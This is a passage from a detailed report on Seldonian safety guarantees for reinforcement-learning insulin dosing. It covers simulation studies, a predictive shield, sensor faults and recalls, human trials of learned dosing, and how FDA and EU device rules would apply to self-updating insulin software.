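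SPIN does this 500 times for a safety test. It divides each forecast's deviation from the original forecast by an estimate of its standard error, and sets the bounds from the spread of the results. Importance sampling makes some days' estimates much noisier than others', which breaks an assumption of the ordinary t-test for a fitted trend. The wild bootstrap allows for this because it preserves the size of each day's error.

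Chandak and colleagues prove that the bounds reach the stated confidence as the record grows without limit. The bounds are approximate for a finite record, so SPIN is quasi-Seldonian. SPIN also reuses test days in later tests to save data, which adds an error that the proof does not cover.

Forecasting is less precise than averaging. At the end of a record, the margin for a straight line fitted to the data is about twice the margin for a plain average, so the line needs four times as many days for the same precision, or about two years instead of six months. More flexible curves generally need even more days, and over a longer record the patient has more time to change in ways the curve doesn't fit.

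### SPIN on a simulated patient

The diabetes experiment used simglucose. Chandak and colleagues moved a virtual patient's body back and forth between two sets of parameters, which changed insulin sensitivity, glucose absorption and other traits. They repeated this at several speeds. The initial CR and CF were close to the best values for the body at the start. For comparison, they also ran an older Seldonian algorithm that ignores change. They tried 1,000 combinations of technical settings for each algorithm at each speed and did not report only the best one.

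SPIN's failure rate stayed near the 5% target. The older algorithm was safe when the body did not change, but failed far more often when it did. Both algorithms improved the average score by a similar amount, because the older one sometimes found better policies than SPIN, but its harmful policies offset that advantage.

Chandak and colleagues tabulate failure rates for a second simulated task, in which software recommends products to a user whose interests change with the seasons:

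| Speed of change | SPIN | Test that ignores change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% |

The older algorithm failed most often when change was slow. Fast change made the scores noisier, which widened the algorithm's margins and made it keep the safe policy more often. A gradual change in a patient's insulin needs could therefore be more dangerous than an obvious one. SPIN's failure rate also slightly exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds.

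The diabetes result is encouraging because the true trend did not exactly match SPIN's curves. But sine and cosine waves fit a body that moves back and forth between two states better than they would fit a growing child. The experiment also defined safety by the overall score, so a policy could pass despite causing more lows if it reduced highs enough. A doctor who wanted to limit lows would have to forecast a measure of lows instead.

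SPIN also forecast only two to eight days ahead before testing again. With a test every eight days, a patient would have about 45 tests a year, and the designer would have to divide δ among them.

SPIN assumes that the noise around the trend is independent from day to day, so a week of flu remains a problem. It also excludes sudden jumps, such as when starting a steroid drug raises insulin needs within a day, which no curve fitted to earlier months would predict. Any method needs some restriction of this kind, because none can forecast a body that may change in any way at any time.

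### When the treatment causes the change

SPIN also excludes change caused by past doses. Repeated lows can weaken the symptoms that warn a person of the next low. A policy that causes more lows this month may therefore make next month's lows more dangerous, whichever policy is then in use.

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, illustrate the problem with a robot that earns 10 points a day for running and 8 for walking. Running wears out its motors, which lowers the future points for both. Running always looks better on the day, so a method that treats the wear as having outside causes will keep choosing it.

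Their method, OPEN, estimates how a policy's score on one day depends on its score the day before. It applies importance sampling twice, to correct for the old policy's effect on the recorded score and on how the patient changed overnight. It then applies the estimated relationship day after day to predict future scores.

The estimated scores are noisy, and noise in the input of a regression makes a relationship look weaker than it is. If the noise varies as much as the true scores, the estimated slope is half the true one. OPEN reduces this error by first predicting each day's score from the estimate for the day before, whose noise is unrelated to that day's, and using the prediction as the input. If the relationships are linear and certain other assumptions hold, its estimates converge to the right values as data accumulate. One of those assumptions is that the patient keeps changing in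 the same way.

OPEN needs a lot of data. With a quarter-size candidate range, both days of a pair fall inside the range only one time in 16, so a 180-day record contains about 11 useful pairs.

In a simulated diabetes test, OPEN predicted future scores better than an earlier forecasting method based on sine and cosine waves. But the changes in that test came only from outside, so the test did not cover the harm that past doses can do. OPEN also gives an estimate without the confidence bound that a Seldonian safety test requires.

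### A different patient

A manufacturer may want to train a policy on some patients and sell it to others. Kwon and colleagues tested how this affects safety. They used eight algorithms that limit expected cost during training, and three groups of virtual patients: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each group included children, adolescents and adults, which gave 72 combinations of algorithm, diabetes group and age group.

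For each of the nine patient groups, Kwon and colleagues trained an algorithm on one virtual patient for 5 million five-minute steps, or about 48 years of simulated treatment. They then ran the resulting policy for seven days on the group's nine other patients, without further training. The policy recommended boluses and food, while background insulin stayed fixed.

Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients in range 83% to 89% of the time. On new patients, this fell to between 74% and 78%, a loss of 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or roughly two to three hours a day. The clinical risk score also rose above the study's limit of 5 for all seven. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, already performed poorly on its training patients, keeping them in range only 37% of the time.

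Training on one patient is a severe test, and a manufacturer would probably use many. In other ways, the simulation was easier than real use. Patients followed every recommendation the simulator's safety rules allowed, and the policy received the time and size of the next scheduled meal up to three hours ahead. A policy dosing a real person would lack much of that information.

None of the eight algorithms was Seldonian. A Seldonian algorithm that learns from a patient's own record does not have to transfer to a different patient, but it is still exposed to the same kind of change, because that patient's insulin sensitivity may change from one year to the next.

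### The predictive shield

Kwon and colleagues also added a shield that forecasts the effect of each recommendation before the patient follows it. The forecaster combines predictions from several neural models of how glucose changes, using weights fitted to the patient's recent data, so it can adapt without retraining. The shield takes the boluses with the highest probability under the policy, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts glucose over the next two hours. If the forecast goes below 80 mg/dL or above an upper limit, the shield makes that choice less likely.

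The abstract reports gains of 13% to 14% in time in range for two strong algorithms, PPO-Lag and CPO. Those gains are in percentage points and apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. The averages below include all eight algorithms.

| Patients | Average gain | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 4.5 points | 8.1 | −0.2 |
| Type 2, pump | 7.8 points | 14.2 | 2.0 |
| Type 2, no pump | 4.4 points | 11.8 | 0.7 |

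For type 1 diabetes, the study reports an average of 6.08 points, but its own results roughly match that figure only if the two algorithms that got slightly worse are left out. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, glucose also became more variable under three algorithms, probably because the shield recommended food that raised glucose quickly.

The shield chooses among the policy's own suggestions, so it can't do much for a bad policy. In some of those cases, a simpler shield with fixed rules did better. The fixed rules were also better at preventing lows, so a doctor who constrained only lows would choose them. With CPO in type 1 diabetes, they reduced the rate of low events from 12.4% to 1.8%, compared with 5.5% for the predictive shield. But they raised the rate of high events from 0.3% to 7.1%, while the predictive shield lowered it to 0.2%.

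### Where the shield stops protecting

The shield turns off its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Small errors near the limit had caused it to recommend food repeatedly, so Kwon and colleagues left this zone to the policy. Below 60, the shield recommends 15 g of carbohydrate and discourages all boluses. The simulator rejects boluses when the sensor reads below 70, and another rule discourages large ones between 70 and 180. A small bolus at 75 can therefore go ahead without a forecast, although a forecast would seem most useful there.

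Even when the forecasts are on, the shield lowers the odds of a dose rather than strictly blocking it. Its mildest penalty divides those odds by about 150. If the policy gave a dangerous dose a 90% chance and a safe one 10%, the dangerous dose would still have a chance of nearly 6% after this penalty. The strongest penalty makes that chance negligible.

Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast is at most 10 mg/dL too high throughout the two hours, with probability at least 1 − α, then a dose that passes the check, with a forecast above 80, keeps glucose above 70 with at least the same probability. They do not show that the forecaster is this accurate. Its average error for type 1 diabetes was 13 mg/dL in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children, even after it adapted to each patient. Some of those forecasts were too low, which does no harm here, but a margin of 10 looks much too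 small for children.

The study also notes that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could make the forecasts wrong. The patient most needs the shield in these situations.

### Errors in the glucose reading

Every guarantee so far concerns the glucose the sensor reports. In the simulator of Kwon and colleagues, readings can drift up to 10% above or below the true value. Suppose a sensor reads 10% too high, and an update lowers a patient's true glucose at night from 75 mg/dL to 65. The sensor reports a fall from 82.5 to 71.5, so the record shows no time below 70 before or after the update. The update would therefore satisfy a constraint on time below 70 even though it causes a low every night.

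A constant sensor error cancels in some comparisons, such as the difference between two average readings, but not when a reading is compared with a threshold. If different sensors have different errors, a long record averages out some of the error, but a fault in a whole product line can affect every sensor a patient uses.

On November 24, 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. The fault came from one production line and involved about 3 million sensors in the United States. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that were "potentially associated" with it. Of these, 57 severe events and no deaths occurred in the United States. KSAT's *Recall issued for certain glucose sensors due to potentially inaccurate readings* (2026) reported 860 serious injuries by January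 7, 2026. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* classified the recall as the most serious type and included instructions for people whose sensors work with a connected insulin delivery device.

Abbott described the danger as too little insulin, because people might skip or delay doses or eat too much. An automated system could also give too little insulin. With a target of 108 and a correction factor of 12.5, a sensor that shows 126 when glucose is 180 reduces the correction dose from 5.8 units to 1.4.

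A learning algorithm would also record lows that never happened. If the false readings began partway through data collection, they would affect all candidate ranges about equally and mostly add noise. But they could make settings with less insulin look like an improvement, and the constraint on lows would not prevent a switch to those settings. A runtime filter would not help, since it uses the same readings. Abbott advised people to use a blood glucose meter when readings did not match their symptoms. Regular meter checks would also give the software an independent measurement, although a few a day would miss most short lows.

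### Monitoring and going back

After an update, the software can keep comparing new days with the old record and return to the initial policy if lows increase. This can limit the harm if the safety test passed a worse policy by chance or the patient's body slowly changes, but detecting an increase takes time. Suppose harmful days rise from 5% under the initial policy to 10% under the new one. A single check with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 65 days of data for a roughly even chance of detecting the increase, and by then the patient has had about three extra harmful days. Checking every day can catch large increases sooner, but each check then needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms rare. Severe lows happen too rarely for either monitoring or the safety test to count enough of them.

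Returning to the initial policy also helps only if that policy still suits the patient. Suppose a doctor set the CR at 8.5, the software later raised it to 9.5, and the patient then became more active and now needs 11. The patient has more lows, so the software returns to 8.5, which increases meal doses and makes the lows worse. The SPIN experiments could not reveal this failure. Harm in them meant doing worse than the safe policy, so returning to that policy always counted as safe, even if the patient's body had changed. A better fallback for lows would be a reduced dose that a doctor had recently reviewed, with an alert to check the settings.

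Changing the policy does not repair a sensor either. If a new sensor reads too low, the software may attribute false lows to a good update. If it reads too high, real lows may not trigger the alarm. The software can look for sudden shifts when the patient changes sensors, but it needs a meter reading to determine which sensor is right.

Stopping insulin in response to an alarm is not always safe. According to *FDA* (2026), a Newsroom America report on an agency notice, Tandem Diabetes recalled certain Tandem Mobi pumps because they could falsely detect a blockage and suspend insulin. Insulin stayed off until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem.

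## What has been shown in people?

No published study appears to have given patients an insulin policy with a stated high-probability guarantee. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched three medical databases up to July 24, 2026 for randomized trials of insulin dosing that used artificial intelligence. They found seven and mentioned no failure probability when describing them. But they weren't looking for one, and they excluded non-randomized studies and papers not in English, so they could have missed a small pilot study.

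Researchers have tested learned dosing without such a guarantee in people, mostly in small and short trials.

### A neural network that copies a controller

One of the seven trials let a neural network control an insulin pump. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes it as the first clinical trial of its kind. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes stayed at a hotel under supervision. Each spent 18 hours on the network and 18 hours on the university's established MPC controller, in random order. Meals and activities were the same both times, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registry record.

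The network had learned to imitate that same controller from about 4.5 million simulated days of its decisions. It did not learn from the participants. "We did not practice learning," the trial's lead investigator, Kovatchev, says in *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*, an interview about the study. The aim was to find out whether a network could do the controller's job at all.

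The network kept glucose in range for nearly as long as the controller did. Rodrigues and colleagues report time in range as 86.08% with the network and 87.25% with the controller, though Al-Dhaleai and colleagues give 87.5% for the controller. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.88% with the network and 1.79% with the controller, a difference of about one minute over the 18 hours. The network needed a sixth of the controller's computing time, so it could run on a pump's small processor.

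When the network and the controller it copied received the same inputs, their insulin rates differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, less than 4% of the average simulated adult's background rate. Copying is a sensible first step because the evidence for the old controller also applies to the network, to the extent that the copy is faithful. But the average difference is a weak test of faithfulness. It would be the same if the network matched the controller 999 times out of 1,000 and ran 31 units an hour too fast the other time. Over five minutes, that one error would deliver an extra 2.6 units.

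More detail is available on a later and much smaller network, part of a system called AIDANET. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and the doses did not differ when glucose was below 70. Six adults then used AIDANET for a week in everyday life. Without announcing meals, they spent 67.7% of the time in range and only 1.6% below 70. The trial was too small for statistical tests comparing AIDANET with the participants' usual systems.

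The people in the hotel trial were also at lower risk than many patients. All of them had already been using Control-IQ, a commercial closed-loop system, for at least a month. According to the registry record, the trial excluded anyone who, in the previous year, had ketoacidosis or low blood sugar severe enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. The trial was also too small, according to the same record, to test formally whether the network was no worse than the controller.

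### Networks that respond to meals

A system that needs no meal announcements has to detect meals itself. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, used a neural network to detect meals and deliver insulin for them. In a randomized crossover trial, the network detected 83.3% of meals, on average 26 minutes after they began, and 16.6% of its detections were false. For someone who eats three meals a day, that is about one undetected meal and one false detection every two days. An undetected meal causes high glucose for some hours, and a dose given after a false detection can cause low glucose.

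The Virginia group has moved on to reinforcement learning for the same task. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a randomized crossover trial of AIDANET with and without a module trained by reinforcement learning to give automatic boluses. According to BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, the plan was for 16 people to spend 18 hours on each version in a hotel between February and July 2025. No results seem to be public yet.

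A longer study, UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, is under way. It is open to adults with type 1 diabetes and takes about nine weeks, mostly at home. Participants use their own closed-loop system for two weeks, AIDANET with its standard automatic bolus for two weeks, and then a version of AIDANET that has learned meal patterns for four weeks. The registry copy on Tundra Space lists 50 participants and an end date of April 2027.

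Even if nobody in these studies has a severe low, the true rate could still be quite high. The table applies the earlier rule that after n days without an event, the 95% upper limit on the daily risk is about 3/n.

| Study | Total days on the new software | Rate of severe lows that zero events could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-net hotel trial | 11 | one every 4 days |
| AIDANET pilot | 42 | one every 2 weeks |
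| Nine-week AIDANET study (planned) | 1,400 | one every 15 months |

Another trial in the review used a learned runtime filter that forecasts low glucose and suspends insulin. The main experimental controller also used heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch to adjust insulin for exercise. Over 76 hours, participants spent 0.96% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL on this controller and 1.30% on a simpler exercise-aware system. Both systems had the same filter, so the trial can't show what the filter contributed.

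### Reinforcement learning in hospitals

Hospitals are a good place to start because staff measure glucose often and can overrule the software. Heart surgery raises glucose in many patients, including those without diabetes. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a dosing model called GLUCOSE, trained on the records of 5,228 heart surgery patients. The model predicts the distribution of outcomes for a dose, not only the average, so it can avoid doses with a small chance of a very bad outcome. However, the predicted distribution is an estimate, with no guaranteed limit on how often it is wrong.

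No patient received insulin based on GLUCOSE's recommendations. Desman and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate its performance from patient records. Among 920 patients held back from training, its estimated score was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. But they had trained 200 models and chosen the one with the best lower confidence bound on those same 920 patients, which favors a model that scored well on them by chance. On 649 patients from a separate, multicenter database, the estimated scores were −0.63 for GLUCOSE and −1.02 for the clinicians, so its advantage was 70% smaller. Differences between the hospitals may explain some of this decrease.

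Desman and colleagues then asked two endocrinologists to write ideal hourly doses for 20 of the patients using the full record, including later glucose readings. GLUCOSE was given only the current state. For the ten patients from the original hospital data, its doses differed from the ideal by 0.90 units on average, compared with 1.97 for the doses patients actually got. For the other ten, the two errors were much closer, at 1.90 and 2.24 units. Two other specialists, who didn't know which doses came from the model, rated it at least as safe as the senior clinicians.

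This is better evidence than the estimated scores alone, but it is evidence about expert opinion. GLUCOSE and the treating staff disagreed most when glucose was around 140 mg/dL. In those cases from the original data, staff gave 5.9 units on average and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The staff may have been giving too much insulin to patients already at the bottom of their 140–180 target, or they may have known something missing from the record, such as that a patient was about to eat. Only 33 of the 6,148 patients in the original data had type 1 diabetes, so the results provide little evidence about people who depend on insulin for life.

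One reinforcement learning system has treated patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial in 16 people with type 2 diabetes, whose average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL. The trial had no comparison group, though, and glucose often falls when people receive close attention. None of the patients had a severe low, but with only 16 patients, the share who would have one could still be as high as 17% (the 95% upper limit).

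The strongest hospital trial in the review compared machine-learning software with senior endocrinologists over five days, in adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes in China. Time in range was 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists, so the software met the trial's standard for being no worse. Hypoglycemia did not increase. Doctors reviewed the software's dose recommendations before use and adopted 98.9% of them, so the trial tested the software only under a doctor's supervision, and the few recommendations they rejected might have included the doses that mattered most.

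### Software that keeps changing a patient's doses

The nearest human parallel to repeated Seldonian updates is a six-month study reported in the University of Virginia's *UVA’s artificial pancreas uses ‘digital twin’ tech to improve diabetes control*. Every two weeks, software fine-tuned each participant's closed-loop system using a digital twin, a simulation fitted to that person. Participants could also try out changes on the twin themselves. Their time in range rose from 72% to 77%, or 72 more minutes a day.

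Updating every two weeks for six months means 13 updates, so each would need a δ of about 0.004 to keep the total failure probability at 5%. Two weeks of data is also far too little for the batch method, because only three or four days would fall inside a quarter-size range. A digital twin can propose changes after two weeks because it uses a model to fill the gaps in the data.

Two trials in the review tested software that personalizes meal doses, as the Seldonian experiments did. ABC4D and PEPPER both look up similar past meals and adjust the new dose according to how those turned out. Neither significantly improved time in range over 12 weeks compared with an ordinary bolus calculator. Time in range rose by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with the calculator. In the PEPPER trial, it was 62.5% with PEPPER and 58.4% with the calculator, but the trial ended early because a device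 it used was discontinued, and many participants dropped out.

PEPPER also had safety limits, which changed about 5% of its recommended doses for the typical participant. The limits and the adaptation were tested together, so their separate effects are unknown.

People accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and tended to cut ABC4D's doses by more. Simulated patients don't change doses this way, and these changes are a problem for any safety test based on past data. If someone trims every dose that looks too large, the data show how the settings perform with those corrections. Settings that are too strong could pass the test and then cause lows once the person trusts the software enough to stop correcting it.

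Frequent dose changes can help a great deal without a learned dosing rule. In another trial, people with type 2 diabetes reported their morning glucose to a voice assistant, which adjusted their background insulin by fixed rules that clinicians had approved. Over eight weeks, they averaged 7.3 dose changes, compared with 1.6 under standard care, and 81.3% reached good glucose control, compared with 25.0%. None had a severe low. Dosing background insulin in type 2 diabetes is easier than dosing mealtime insulin in type 1, but a learning algorithm that needs six months before its first change should still be compared with simple rules like these, as well as with leaving the settings alone.

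*New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (University of Virginia, 2026) describes a newer trial in which 30 people adjusted their insulin for 16 weeks. Some used a continuous glucose monitor and got weekly advice from an algorithm, while the others checked their own blood sugar. The university reports better management with the algorithm, but the result is harder to interpret because some of the benefit may have come from the monitor.

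### Adaptive systems on the market

Several products already adapt to their users. Beta Bionics' iLet, a closed-loop pump, starts from the user's body weight and then adjusts its own dosing, so nobody sets a CR or CF. Its main trial was larger and longer than the studies of neural networks. Adults and children with type 1 diabetes used either the iLet or their standard care for 13 weeks, and the iLet group finished with lower glycated hemoglobin, a measure of average glucose.

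Time below 54 mg/dL was practically the same in both groups. Drug Topics' *Improved Glycemic Control, Time in Target Range Found with iLet Bionic Pancreas* reports 17.7 severe lows per 100 participant-years with the iLet and 10.8 under standard care. The p-value was 0.39, so if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about two trials out of five. The iLet may therefore cause more severe lows, fewer, or the same number. Time below 54 is also an uncertain stand-in for severe lows, since it can stay level while the rate of severe lows appears to rise by more than half.

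The evidence for closed-loop systems as a group is much stronger. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 28 randomized trials in type 1 diabetes, in which all the systems reduced time below range and had similar rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis. These averages are good reason to offer someone a closed-loop pump, but they don't show whether the changes the pump makes for that person next month will be safe.

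Newer products give software more of that responsibility. Reports on December 3, 2026 announced the clearance of 3D Intelligence, a new algorithm for the iLet. Diabeloop's DBLG2 is another closed-loop system that adapts to its user. DreaMed's MODI, cleared in September 2026, can advise patients without a clinician reviewing each change. A limit on the chance of a harmful update would be most useful in a product like MODI, because the patient may be the only person who sees the advice before it takes effect.

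### Why a good trial result doesn't establish the guarantee

A trial usually estimates the average effect of one version of an algorithm on a group of people. A Seldonian guarantee limits how often the algorithm's changes to a person's settings harm that person. Suppose a program updates the settings of 100 patients. Ninety spend 10 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, and the other ten spend 30 more. The average time below 70 mg/dL falls by six minutes a day, so the trial is a success, but the program has harmed 10% of its users, twice what a δ of 0.05 would allow.

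Conversely, an algorithm that returns No Solution Found for nearly everyone satisfies the guarantee but would look useless in a trial.

Trials can detect harms that nobody wrote into a constraint. The iLet trial, for instance, counted cases of ketoacidosis and found none in either group. Trials also include real sensors, missed meals and people who override the software, so a safety guarantee can't replace a trial.

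A trial could test the guarantee directly, but it would have to evaluate each update separately, as the simulations did. A patient could alternate between the old and new settings, for example week by week. If daily penalties averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20, as in the earlier example, it would take about 120 days to have an even chance of detecting that an update had raised the penalty by 20%.

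The trial would also need 59 patients with no harmful updates, as with the simulated trials, or 153 patients with three, to show a failure rate below 5%, even if researchers could tell for certain whether each update was harmful. Each patient would need about six months of random daily settings to produce the data, then four months of alternating. Checking a single update would therefore take about ten months per person, while most trials of learned dosing so far have lasted between 18 hours and 16 weeks.

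## What do regulators ask for before a learning controller is sold?

To sell insulin-dosing software in the United States, a company has to show the FDA that the software works in patients and that the company has controlled a list of known hazards. It doesn't have to prove a limit on the probability of harm.

The FDA created a category for such software, the interoperable automated glycemic controller, after Tandem Diabetes Care applied in July 2019 to market its Control-IQ algorithm. The rule, 21 CFR 862.1356, appears in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). These controllers calculate drug doses from glucose and other measurements and command a connected pump to deliver them. They are in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes, so the manufacturer must meet extra requirements called special controls and submit a 510(k), an application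 showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

### What the special controls require

The clinical data must represent the people who will use the controller and the situations they will use it in. If the controller works with several types of insulin, the company needs data on each or a good reason for leaving one out. The label must warn against use in children unless there is evidence that they can use it safely. If the FDA considers it necessary, the company must also keep collecting data after the controller goes on sale to look for rare harms such as severe low blood sugar.

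The special controls require the company to show that it has controlled every hazard, including inappropriate drug delivery, but they set no maximum dose and let the company choose its methods. For example, it could cap insulin on board or suspend the pump based on a forecast.

If the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, treatment must stay safe during the gap and after contact returns. According to an FDA summary reposted by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, the Omnipod 5 delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin after 20 minutes without glucose data.

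The FDA requires the controller to log its commands, the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms and the responses to them, and each loss of contact. These records help investigators find out why a pump gave a certain dose. A Seldonian safety test would also need the CR and CF drawn each morning and the probability of drawing them. A manufacturer could log these too, since the FDA's list is only a minimum.

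The company also needs a training plan for users and healthcare providers, and a study showing that the intended users can operate the device safely.

None of these requirements includes a failure probability. The special controls use the phrase "as determined by FDA" ten times, which leaves the agency to judge in each case how much evidence is enough. The label must give the rates of severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis seen in the clinical study, but the rule sets no maximum for either. When the agency authorized the first controller, it warned that incorrect calculations and delays in insulin delivery could still occur, as MobiHealthNews reported.

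Software that only recommends new settings falls under a separate rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*. That rule would probably cover a Seldonian algorithm that sent its proposed CR and CF to a doctor, but an algorithm that changed the pump's settings itself would more likely count as part of a controller.

### Locked, adaptive and retrained software

A locked algorithm gives the same dose for the same inputs until the manufacturer releases a new version. An adaptive algorithm changes some numbers for each patient by a fixed rule, which the FDA has already reviewed. For instance, a pump might recompute the basal rate every week from the patient's recent insulin use. Other software retrains its model after sale, so the rule itself changes. A neural network refitted to new data may respond badly to a reading it used to handle well.

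Algorithm 12, the batch procedure of Thomas and colleagues, looks most like the adaptive kind. Its candidates, test and δ are fixed before any data come in, and only CR and CF change. A manufacturer could argue that, once the FDA has cleared the procedure, individual updates need no further permission. The FDA might disagree, because its guidance on planned changes to AI devices covers changes that software makes automatically, including those for individual patients. The agency encourages manufacturers to consult it before they apply.

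### The change control plan

Some changes to a device normally require a new application. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers describe such changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan, which they include in the original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

The agency first published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version on August 18, 2025, according to National Law Review. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it recommends the same three parts as before:

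1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them.
3. An assessment of their impact, including benefits and risks.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains each part. The description should list a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It should specify whether software or a person makes each change, how often, and whether every device changes in the same way. The agency suggests "boundaries or guardrails" on how far automatic changes can go. The protocol should cover the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and how updates reach users, and it should set the pass criteria in advance. The impact assessment should cover each change alone and all of them together.

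The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorized plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law. The agency can then seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

The 2024 guidance uses six hypothetical devices as examples, none of which doses insulin. The closest is a program that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows its manufacturer to retrain it for patients with a particular condition. But in one scenario the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it needs a new application. An insulin company could face the same problem if it planned to count episodes of low blood sugar with one sensor but ended up using another.

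### A Seldonian update as a planned change

The FDA doesn't mention Seldonian algorithms or ask for a δ in its 2024 guidance, so the mapping below is an interpretation. It uses the CR and CF limits from Thomas and colleagues' experiments and assumes that the software changes the settings automatically.

| Part of the plan | Seldonian counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the change | Clinician-set range | CR from 8.5 to 11, CF from 10 to 15 |
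| Criterion for passing | Safety test | No increase in the low-glucose penalty |
| Stated error rate | δ | 0.05 for each update |
| Result of a failed test | No Solution Found | The old settings stay |

The last row fits a Seldonian algorithm best. The FDA wants the protocol to state that if a change fails its criteria and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer will record the failure and not make the change. A Seldonian algorithm already keeps the old settings in that case, so the manufacturer would only have to record the failure.

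The agency also asks manufacturers to compare each modified device with the original version and the most recent one. For insulin settings, the comparison with the original would keep an unsafe update from becoming the standard for judging the next one.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer would have to state both a failure probability δ for each update and a total for the whole series, and divide that total among the updates. The plan would also have to allow for the longer wait that stricter tests require.

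### Where the fit is poor

The FDA asks manufacturers how they will check that an improvement in one area doesn't cause an unacceptable decline in another. A constraint that limits only low blood glucose doesn't check whether high blood glucose gets worse, so the plan would also need a constraint on highs.

The agency also expects test data to be independent of training data and generally to come from different sites. One patient's record can't provide data from different sites, and Algorithm 12 doesn't keep the test data independent, because it uses the same days of data to choose among candidates and to test them. The version that splits the data would be easier to explain to a reviewer. With either version, the manufacturer would probably have to test the whole procedure on many patients at several sites, and then let the software run the safety test on each new patient's own record.

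The FDA allows a manufacturer to repeat a failed performance test if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Suppose a faulty sensor spoiled two months of readings. The manufacturer can reasonably discard them if it would have done so whatever the test result. But if it looks for faulty sensors only after failed tests, unsafe settings get extra chances to pass, and the true failure rate can rise above δ.

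The plan also barely covers the months before an update, when the software varies a patient's settings at random to collect data. The manufacturer would need clinical evidence that this period is safe too. The FDA also asks whether data collection complies with the rules on human subjects and clinical investigations. Deliberately giving a patient some settings that may be worse, to learn from them, looks much more like an experiment than a doctor's routine dose adjustment does.

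### What δ leaves out

The calculation of δ assumes that the software works as intended. Suppose a programmer mixes up the two units for glucose. The preprint by Thomas and colleagues penalizes readings below 6 mmol/L, which is 108 mg/dL. If the software passes the formula readings in mg/dL, even a dangerously low reading of 40 counts as far above 6 and gets no penalty. Every day then has a low-glucose penalty of zero, so the t-test adds no margin and all 27 candidates pass. Every reading also looks much too high, so the algorithm would probably choose the range that gives the most insulin, which could kill the patient even though the mathematics of the guarantee is correct.

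The special controls require secure connections between devices and testing for hidden software flaws, though testing cannot prove there are none. For learning software, the FDA also asks how manufacturers will stop someone from adding or deleting data to influence a model. An attacker who removed the nights with low blood glucose from a patient's record could get harmful settings through the safety test without changing the algorithm. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives the agency's current recommendations on device design and documentation.

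People can also undermine the guarantee. A doctor who means to enter a minimum CR of 8.5 might type 5.8, and the software would then permit much larger meal doses. A patient might think "95% safe" refers to severe lows. A manufacturer would have to test whether doctors and patients understand the settings, as well as whether they can use the pump. The FDA has listed two relevant guidance documents as still to be finalized, one on human factors and one on managing AI devices throughout their life. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

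The agency asks how data will stay relevant as patients and clinical practice change, how the manufacturer will handle missing data, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. These questions cover some of the right problems, but a manufacturer can answer them all without justifying the statistical assumptions that one patient's days are independent and that next winter will resemble the last. Missing readings need particular care because, if a sensor tends to lose contact at night, the record could omit many of the lows that the safety test is supposed to count.

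### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017) puts closed-loop systems in class III, its highest risk class. An independent organization called a notified body reviews the manufacturer's evidence and must approve later changes that could affect safety. The manufacturer also has to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. It would therefore need a better reason for choosing a δ of 0.05 than that a smaller δ takes longer to test.

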